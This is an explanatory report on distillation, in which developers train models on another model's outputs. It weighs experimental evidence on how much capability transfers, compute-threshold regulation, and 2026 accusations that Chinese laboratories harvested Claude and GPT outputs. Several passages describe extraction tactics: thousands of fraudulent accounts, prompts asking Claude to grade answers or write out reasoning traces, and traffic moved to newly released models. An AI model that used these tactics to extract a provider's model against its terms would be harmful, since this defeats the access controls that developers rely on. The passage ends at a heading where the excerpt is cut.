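# How cheap imitation of frontier AI models affects races between developers and regulation based on computing power

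## What does it mean to copy a frontier model through its outputs?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people use to write text and computer code, answer technical questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts. Asking it a question costs very little. Anyone with an account can send it prompts and keep the answers, and another developer can train its own model on them. Engineers call this distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

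Distillation matters outside engineering because of the gap between those two costs. A company that paid for the original research may struggle to earn the money back if rivals can copy much of the result for the price of an account. Some laws also single out powerful models by how much computation was used to train them, but a student model may owe part of its ability to computation that somebody else paid for. How serious either problem is depends on what the student learns from the teacher, which depends on how developers train models.

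### How developers train a model, and where a teacher comes in

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of information about language and the world but does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

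Developers instill that habit through supervised fine-tuning. They continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a good response, and the model learns to produce similar responses. Apart from the data, the calculations are essentially the same as in pre-training.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without giving the model a response to imitate. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers have relied on this method to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought, or reasoning trace) before giving a final answer. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share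 of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger.

Post-training is also where another model's outputs are most useful. The obvious use is as example answers for supervised fine-tuning, with or without the reasoning trace. But Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training, shows that synthetic data (training data that comes at least partly from another model) is used in almost every step. A strong model can write new prompts, filter out poor examples, judge which of two answers is better, or verify answers to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several of these uses in traffic it traced to rival laboratories. The traffic included prompts for Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and others for it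 to write out the reasoning behind an already complete answer, which yields reasoning traces in bulk.

A student model can learn by imitating the teacher's example answers, but it can also train on the teacher's grades. In that case it writes its own answers and keeps those that score well, so its training data may contain none of the teacher's sentences. Anyone who looks for copying by searching for borrowed phrases would miss it.

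### From probabilities to plain text

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models, not to copy a rival's. At Google, the most accurate systems for recognising images or speech were too slow and expensive to serve to large numbers of users. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed training a small network to match a large one. This works well because the large network gives a probability for every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a photograph of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

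In formal terms, the network computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer i and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so differences among the very unlikely answers become large enough to train on. The student learns to match these flattened probabilities, called "soft targets", at the same high temperature, then runs at T = 1 once trained.

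Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the data used to train the smaller network. After they corrected one setting, the network's overall bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probability the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

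Copying is harder with sentences than with digits, because nobody can list the probability of every possible sentence. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) compressed translation systems by having the teacher translate every sentence in the training set, keeping the best translation a search could find, and training the student on those translations as if people had written them. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality, even though a single output accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average in their English–German experiments. Kim and Rush owned the teacher, but the last step of their method uses only the teacher's text, which is what developers sell through an interface.

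"Distillation" now has two meanings, which Lambert separates. In the technical sense, a student model learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. In the colloquial sense, which people mean when they say a Chinese model distils from GPT or Claude, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's text outputs. Mathematically, this second method is supervised fine-tuning on examples generated by the teacher.

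An outsider who gets only text is at some disadvantage, because the text records one choice at each position, while the full distribution would show how the teacher rated every alternative. The student also trains on passages that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, and one error can lead to text unlike anything in its training examples. Lambert borrows a result from the theory of imitation learning. If the student errs at a rate ε per step, the expected loss over an answer of L steps can grow as fast as εL². If the teacher corrects the student on the student's own attempts, the bound falls to εL. Lambert concedes that for language models this is more an analogy than a theorem, but it explains why laboratories have taken up "on-policy" distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores every token. That method needs the teacher's probabilities, and it normally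 needs both models to divide text into tokens in the same way. Neither condition is much of an obstacle within one company's family of models. A rival with an ordinary account can only approximate the method, by sending the student's attempts to the teacher and asking for a critique. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this among the methods in use.

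Another obstacle is that companies running closed reasoning models no longer return full reasoning traces, which are valuable training material. Copiers must therefore extract the traces, reconstruct them, or use a teacher model with public weights.

The datasets used to copy models this way have grown. Lambert puts Stanford's Alpaca, an early public example from 2023, at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Experiments are needed to determine how much ability such datasets transfer.

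### Stolen weights, open weights and reinvention

Distilling a model is different from stealing its weights, though politicians and journalists often describe distillation as theft of a model. Stealing the weights means taking a file, which for today's leading models is probably several terabytes, according to Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Whoever holds that file has everything the model can do and can modify it at will, without needing the research team or the months of training behind it. Distillation yields only a sample of the model's behaviour, and the copier still needs a base model, chips, engineers and a training process that can use the sample. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work, but Toner is firm that nobody can steal a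 whole model that way.

Using an open-weight model is different from copying a model through its outputs. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, and anyone may download, run and fine-tune them within the terms of the licence. With a closed-weight model, outsiders can only send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Developers often combine the two methods by training an open-weight model on another model's outputs. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) recounts how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning traces from its model R1 to fine-tune compact models from the open Qwen and Llama families. Alibaba and Meta had already pre-trained these models, which gained much of their reasoning ability from R1.

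A rival may also arrive at a similar ability through its own experiments, without using the leader's outputs. This work is seldom fully independent, because researchers read each other's papers and change employers. As Toner points out, a valuable training secret may be only a sentence or two long, so a researcher can easily remember it and take it to a new job. A benchmark score can't be used to tell which of these routes produced it, and a single company can use several. Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a redesign of the model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) and other changes that, with a million tokens of context, cut the computation per token to 27% of what the company's previous model needed. A model doesn't gain that kind of efficiency by learning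 to imitate another model's answers. So even if Anthropic's attribution is right, the rest of DeepSeek's work isn't necessarily copied.

### A dispute about permission

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then distilled them into the single model it released. Hugging Face found similar methods at several other laboratories in 2026, usually with teacher models that were no bigger than the student but more specialised.

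Developers use distillation to build frontier models as well as to catch up with them. Inside a laboratory, merging several specialists through distillation can produce one model with a range that none of its teachers had. This qualifies a common claim, found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher, though it can speed the spread of advanced abilities. The claim still seems right when a follower trains on a leader's answers.

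The complaint is about unauthorised distillation, and hardly anyone objects to the technique itself. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" in the same document in which it accuses three Chinese laboratories of abusing it. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also recognised distillation as a useful research method when they condemned Chinese companies' conduct in a September 2026 advisory, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The leading American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories gained access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

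The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive licence. Distillation that breaks the provider's terms is unauthorised, and the companies prefer to call it "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". The training calculations can be identical in both cases. Legally, breaking terms of service is primarily a breach of contract, and Toner says only that recreating a competitor's training data might count as improper acquisition of trade secrets.

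### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For language models a rule of thumb gives a good first estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion tokens of pre-training data. The estimate for pre-training is therefore 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²), or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

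This figure leaves out post-training and is only 3% below 10²⁵, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Whether a model reaches the threshold can therefore depend on which compute the regulator counts. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

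Suppose that the developer of such a model fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of a rival's output, a dataset the size of OpenThoughts 3. By the same rule, this adds about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/3,300 of the pre-training total, however much the fine-tuning improves the model's abilities.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on a model's developer. Lawmakers chose compute because developers can estimate it before a model is finished, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

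### From copying to racing

Economists call it a race when several firms invest in the same innovation and the first to reach it earns more than the others. How much each firm spends depends largely on how much more the winner can expect to earn than the followers.

If a model's outputs carry its capability, rivals could train on any answer the leader sells, and the leader may lose part of the return on its research. That could persuade it to spend less. It could equally push the leader to hurry, since a lead of only a few months leaves little time to recoup the investment, and a developer in a hurry may test less before release. Capable models may also start to appear below the compute thresholds at which legal duties apply. But if outputs carry mostly the original model's style and little of its ability, neither leaders nor regulators would have much to fear from distillation.

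## How much capability passes to a model trained on another's outputs?

In 2023 the evidence suggested that a model trained on another's outputs picks up its style more than its capability. Several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the developers of one, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own copies of ChatGPT and testing them more thoroughly.

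### Style without ability

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. This came from nearly 90,000 examples that other people had already published, mostly conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good.

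On standard tests of knowledge and programming, however, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, fell from 20% to 15% for the 13B model, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The training changed the models' style instead. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the copy did so 81% of the time. This was close to the 83% rate at which a second answer from ChatGPT was also a list. The copies had also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone, and a rater who doesn't know the subject can easily mistake a confident answer for a correct one.

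Gudibande and colleagues got better results from a narrower experiment in the same paper. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained only on those. The 13B model's score rose from 20% to 27%, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, because an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, which favours a model trained on answers of a few words over one trained on chat. The same effect could explain part of the fall to 15%.

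"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that imitation adds little capability because a language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. The imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, far too little to supply what LLaMA lacked. Moving to a larger base model improved the scores much more than adding more of ChatGPT's text. The paper also concludes that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's product. That conclusion has held up better than the claim in the title.

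### Reasoning traces and stronger base models

By January 2025 copiers had better base models, because Alibaba and Meta were giving away models much stronger than the original LLaMA. They also had better material to copy. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 gave a conclusion and perhaps a short justification, whereas a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and includes false starts, checks and corrections. In fine-tuning, the student is trained to predict every token of the trace. A student that has learned to write such traces also does more computation on each question.

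In the best-known test, DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It did not also train them with reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores on AIME 2024 (a school mathematics competition with 30 hard problems), MATH-500 (easier competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 science questions at PhD level) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

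| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
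| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

On AIME, even the smallest student beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning traces and scored 9.3%. But the student scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

These scores don't show how much the students learned from R1, because the base models could already do some of this. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the 32B model: 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on GPQA. Relative to those scores, training on R1's outputs closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME but only 58% on GPQA. GPQA depends more on knowing science, so this looks like a much milder form of the 2023 result. The Llama student, which has more than twice the parameters of the 32B Qwen student, fits this reading because it scored slightly lower on AIME and slightly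 higher on GPQA.

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32B model could do as well without a teacher, by giving the same base model more than 10,000 steps of large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. It scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled student on both. For a developer with a mid-sized model, distillation was therefore cheaper than reinforcement learning and worked better. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that going beyond the present limits may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek owned its teacher and could train on complete traces, unlike a customer of a closed model.

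Small differences in these scores mean little. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 25 runs of one of the R1 students on the 2024 problems, with scores ranging from 56.7% to 80.0% and averaging 70%. A single run could have put that student level with its teacher or more than 20 points behind.

### How few examples are enough

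Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how little of a teacher's output a student needs. They collected 59,029 questions and recorded the reasoning traces and answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model gave for them. They then cut the pool to 1,000 examples by dropping questions that two Qwen models could already solve and selecting from the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning the 32B Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

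Training on 1,000 examples from the Gemini teacher raised the student's AIME accuracy from 26.7% to 50.0% and its GPQA accuracy from 49.0% to 56.6%. A technique called budget forcing, which requires no further training, raised these scores to 56.7% and 59.6%. Gemini itself scored 60.0% on AIME. In budget forcing, the program keeps the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. The 1,000 examples produced about half the AIME gain that 800,000 examples produced in the R1 student of the same size, although the two students had different teachers.

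The choice of examples mattered a lot. The model scored 36.7% on AIME after training on a thousand examples picked at random, and 26.7% after training on a thousand picked only for variety of subject, which was no better than its score before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, only one problem better than the selected thousand, but took more than 50 times the computing time. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the selected set correct.

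The model can't have learned much mathematics from a thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the ability to reason from pre-training and that fine-tuning only activated it. This fits the 2023 account of fine-tuning, and another comparison supports it. Bespoke Labs, a data company, published 17,000 traces from R1. A 32B Qwen student fine-tuned on them improved greatly, scoring 63.3% on AIME 2024, as *s1* reports. A 7B student fine-tuned on the same kind of data did not improve. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 14.3%, compared with 15.0% for the plain 7B model.

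Recent base models may have been trained on reasoning traces from other companies' models found on the web, in which case some of the ability that fine-tuning "activates" came from those models. To test this possibility, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning experiment on a 7B mathematics model that Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model appeared. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so a base model can acquire some of this ability without training on such traces.

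### When a better teacher does not help

One would expect a student to do better with a stronger teacher, but this often fails. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied why under controlled conditions. They trained teachers and students from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured cross-entropy, the average error in predicting the next token. Lower is better. For ordinary pre-training, a model with N parameters and D training tokens has a loss of roughly

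L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where E is the error that no model can remove and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. More parameters and more data both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns. For a distilled student the loss depends on its own size, on the number of tokens it distils from, and on the teacher's loss:

L_S = f(N_S, D_S, L_T)

The teacher's size and training data matter only through L_T, that is, through how good the teacher turned out to be.

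Training the same student model on a better teacher's outputs improves the student at first, but as the teacher gets better still, the student stops improving and then gets worse. Engineers call this the capacity gap. It arises because a better teacher's predictions are harder for the student to match. Busbridge and colleagues show that the effect depends on the difference in learning capacity between teacher and student, and that size is only one part of that capacity.

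Their law also implies that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the amount of training is below a threshold, which rises with the size of the student, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data and computation, a student trained in the ordinary way does at least as well. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, training the student directly is a better use of the computation. A copier always meets the second condition, because somebody else has paid for the teacher. The law's constants don't carry over to copying through an API, though, because Busbridge and colleagues gave the student the teacher's full probabilities and trained it from scratch, whereas an API customer buys text and fine-tunes a finished base model.

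Guha and colleagues saw something similar with text alone. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying one step at a time in the recipe for a reasoning dataset. Training on outputs from QwQ-32B, an open Alibaba model, produced better students than training on R1's, although R1 scored higher on the tests. They therefore used QwQ-32B as the teacher for their final dataset, OpenThoughts 3. A 7B Qwen student trained on it averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, against 42.9% for the 7B student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Part of this lead is doubtful, because Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2% on GPQA, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%. With DeepSeek's figure, the advantage on GPQA shrinks from 20.5 points to 4.6.

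Even so, the average was more than double the starting model's 24.0%. Filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference, which fits the result from *s1*. Collecting up to 16 different answers to each question from the teacher helped, so a copier who runs short of good questions can buy more answers to the old ones.

### Copying closed commercial models

Most of these students were trained on outputs from open models, but *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used outputs from commercial ones: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, tested on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and the harder MATH. The control was the same model trained on questions and final answers without any reasoning.

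| Training data for the 3B student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school arithmetic in GSM8K, the reasoning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, but on MATH it added between one and five points. A 3B model may be too weak for competition problems, and the training limited each example to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for a long solution. The near-zero scores in the top row suggest that the untuned model mostly failed to produce an answer the grader could read. If so, some of the gain on GSM8K came from the student learning to set out a solution and finish it.

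Their main experiment used the 7B model distilled from R1, which anyone can download for free, as the teacher. Training on its traces took the same 3B model to about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, so the student learned no more from the three companies' models than from this small one. This is a poor test of what a large developer could extract from a frontier model, but it shows that a high score after copying isn't evidence of a frontier teacher. Companies that sell closed models can alter their outputs to make them less useful for training, but Allouah and colleagues found that such defences protect much less than they appear to when the student gives extra weight to the most informative examples.

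### Agents

Much of the commercial value of recent models lies in agentic work, in which a model carries out a task on a computer over many steps. Each training example for this work is a trajectory, the full record of a model's commands and the computer's responses. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (*OpenThoughts-Agent*, 2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories. The model's average score on seven agentic benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software, rose from 29.1% to 54.0%.

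*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) reports a higher score on the same benchmark, 61.7%, for a model trained on more than 200,000 trajectories from two open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. The model scored 36.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version. The paper warns that students probably inherit their teachers' systematic errors. By October 2026 researchers were using even larger sets. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes about 430,000 trajectories covering office-type knowledge work and web search as well as programming, most of them from GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

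In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers to test whether a frontier agent teaches better than a weaker one. They turned technical questions from the website Stack Overflow into tasks a program could check, and had every teacher work through the same text-only interface. For each teacher, they kept about 8,100 successful trajectories from a shared set of tasks and trained identical students on them. They then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks.

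| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the best agent but the worst teacher, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the reverse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the two models work. DeepSeek averaged 7.3 turns per task and kept looking at files before changing them, while Claude averaged 3.8 and usually made the change directly. Only 2.5% of Claude's actions followed an inspection of the file or folder concerned, compared with 13.4% of DeepSeek's. A student that copies Claude's shortcuts presumably can't tell when they are safe.

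To test this explanation, they hid the inspection steps from the 32B student during training, and its score dropped from 20.6% to 13.8%. Training on the longest successful attempts at a task gave slightly worse results than training on the shortest, so length itself did not help. A 32B student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed trajectories still scored 16.1%, slightly better than one trained on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones. As with the wrong answers in *s1*, much of what the student learns is how to work through a task.

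However, the experiment's design puts strong teachers at a disadvantage. To compare like with like, Yang and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved. This removes the main reason to pay for a better agent, which is to get solutions to tasks that the others fail, and a copier would collect exactly those solutions. The students also scored far below Claude, whichever teacher they had. Even after training on all 15,300 trajectories, the 32B student reached only 24.3%.

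### How much computation copying saves

For developers short of chips, the amount of computation that copying can replace matters more than benchmark scores. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. It estimates that training on a leader's outputs lets a developer get close to the leader's broad abilities with several times less computation. The reduction is probably less than tenfold, though it could be much larger for a developer that cares only about a few narrow skills. The essay presents this estimate as a weak guess from patchy evidence.

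Some of the evidence comes from models trained on R1's outputs. Matching their scores by pre-training alone would take several times more computation for GPQA and hundreds or thousands of times more for MATH. The difference between the two benchmarks is a reason for caution, as the essay points out. The MATH figure also combines the effect of learning from a teacher with that of switching to long reasoning. DeepSeek's 32B model reached 91.6% on MATH-500 by reinforcement learning alone, against 94.3% with R1 as its teacher. So most of that gain was possible without copying another model, though it required a lot of computation.

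The essay also says that the students learned from R1's probabilities for each token, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes only ordinary fine-tuning on generated samples. This correction helps Epoch AI's case because it means the students needed only text, the kind of output an outsider can buy.

To estimate how much broad ability distillation passes on, Epoch AI uses Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other training methods, so the essay treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. That limit is reasonable for Olmo 3 but doesn't apply to a developer that copies more aggressively or from a stronger teacher.

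The remaining evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which are plausibly several times smaller than the models they come from and only somewhat worse. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini just 56% of the time. I don't rely much on this figure because OpenAI has the teacher's weights and can use methods that outsiders can't, and because the 2023 copies also looked as good as ChatGPT when judged by human preference. The essay itself notes that mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

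These savings are also hard to compare because they are in different units. Olmo 3 needed fewer training tokens, while the mini models needed fewer parameters. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so reducing one reduces compute only if the other stays the same. Epoch AI's standard for broad ability requires a student to keep about 95% of its teacher's performance. R1's 32B student meets this standard on MATH-500 but keeps only 91% on AIME and 87% on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. It also isn't much smaller than R1 in use, with 32 billion active parameters to R1's 37 billion.

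"Several-fold" is therefore plausible, but a factor of two would fit this evidence nearly as well. The estimate also covers only the training of a model. Developers use most of their computation for experiments, and Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still devote much more to experiments than to their final training runs. If copying replaced most of the research, one would expect the final runs to use more than the experiments.

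### Knowledge, breadth and the frontier

Methods of working transfer to a student model most easily, especially in mathematics and programming. Ways of responding also transfer easily, including good ones. The 2023 copies of ChatGPT produced less toxic text than their base models because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Knowledge transfers poorly. Training on over a million reasoning traces did not give the 7B OpenThoughts 3 student facts it lacked. Its average score more than doubled, but its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

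Breadth is harder to judge, because a student improves mostly on the kinds of task the copier thought to ask about. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of choosing tasks, with the same number of trajectories for each. An 8B student solved between 0% and 32% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the choice, which made more difference than any other step in their recipe. Their final 32B model also improved unevenly. It rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a medical benchmark they had not used during development, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages. The experiments give no sign that a copier can reproduce a leader's full range without knowing which tasks to ask about.

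The student models in these experiments were small. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and most had 32 billion or fewer. A company trying to catch up with the frontier starts from a far larger base model and does its own reinforcement learning. Its model might gain less from copying because it can already do much of what the teacher would show it, or more because strong base models have so far made better use of the same traces. Raoof and colleagues found that an 8B model did better with imitation followed by reinforcement learning than with imitation alone, so copied data may be most useful as a starting point for a developer's own training. These experiments also don't test the use of the teacher as a grader.

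Settling this question would require training the same large model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without. Few academic groups could afford that, and a company that had done it would have little reason to publish the result.

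## How much do rival developers owe to copied outputs?

Experiments can show what a student model might gain from a teacher, but the evidence of what any particular company took comes from accusations. During 2026, American developers published counts of suspicious requests, and three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China.

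### What the developers and agencies reported

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax wanted Claude's programming and tool-use skills. Moonshot wanted those too, along with computer vision and, later, Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that data attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

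Anthropic gave its largest figure in a June letter to two US senators. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

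OpenAI and Google disclosed less. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Google described an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, but did not name the attacker.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies added two more companies, StepFun and Z.AI, and said all six had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They listed the models that several of the companies had copied from and the skills those companies wanted, but published no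 logs or samples that outsiders could check.

### What the accused companies and other Chinese voices reply

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter either. The Chinese government answered in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled from Chinese models. The spokesperson also pointed to how soon Chinese models follow American ones. A short delay is weak evidence for either side, because one would expect it from both a strong competitor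 and a fast copier.

The claim about American companies has some support. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, began fine-tuning its model Inkling with text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, though, so Thinking Machines could do this lawfully and without false accounts. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites the coding tool Cursor, but its Composer 2 model was built by reusing Kimi K2.5's open weights, not by copying outputs. The article's better argument is that Chinese laboratories have published several efficient network designs, which they couldn't have got by distillation.

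Not everyone in China dismisses the charge. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, has urged the country's AI developers to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, seemed to confirm in an interview that the practice was widespread. Both remarks appear in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours a tougher response.

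### How much text changed hands

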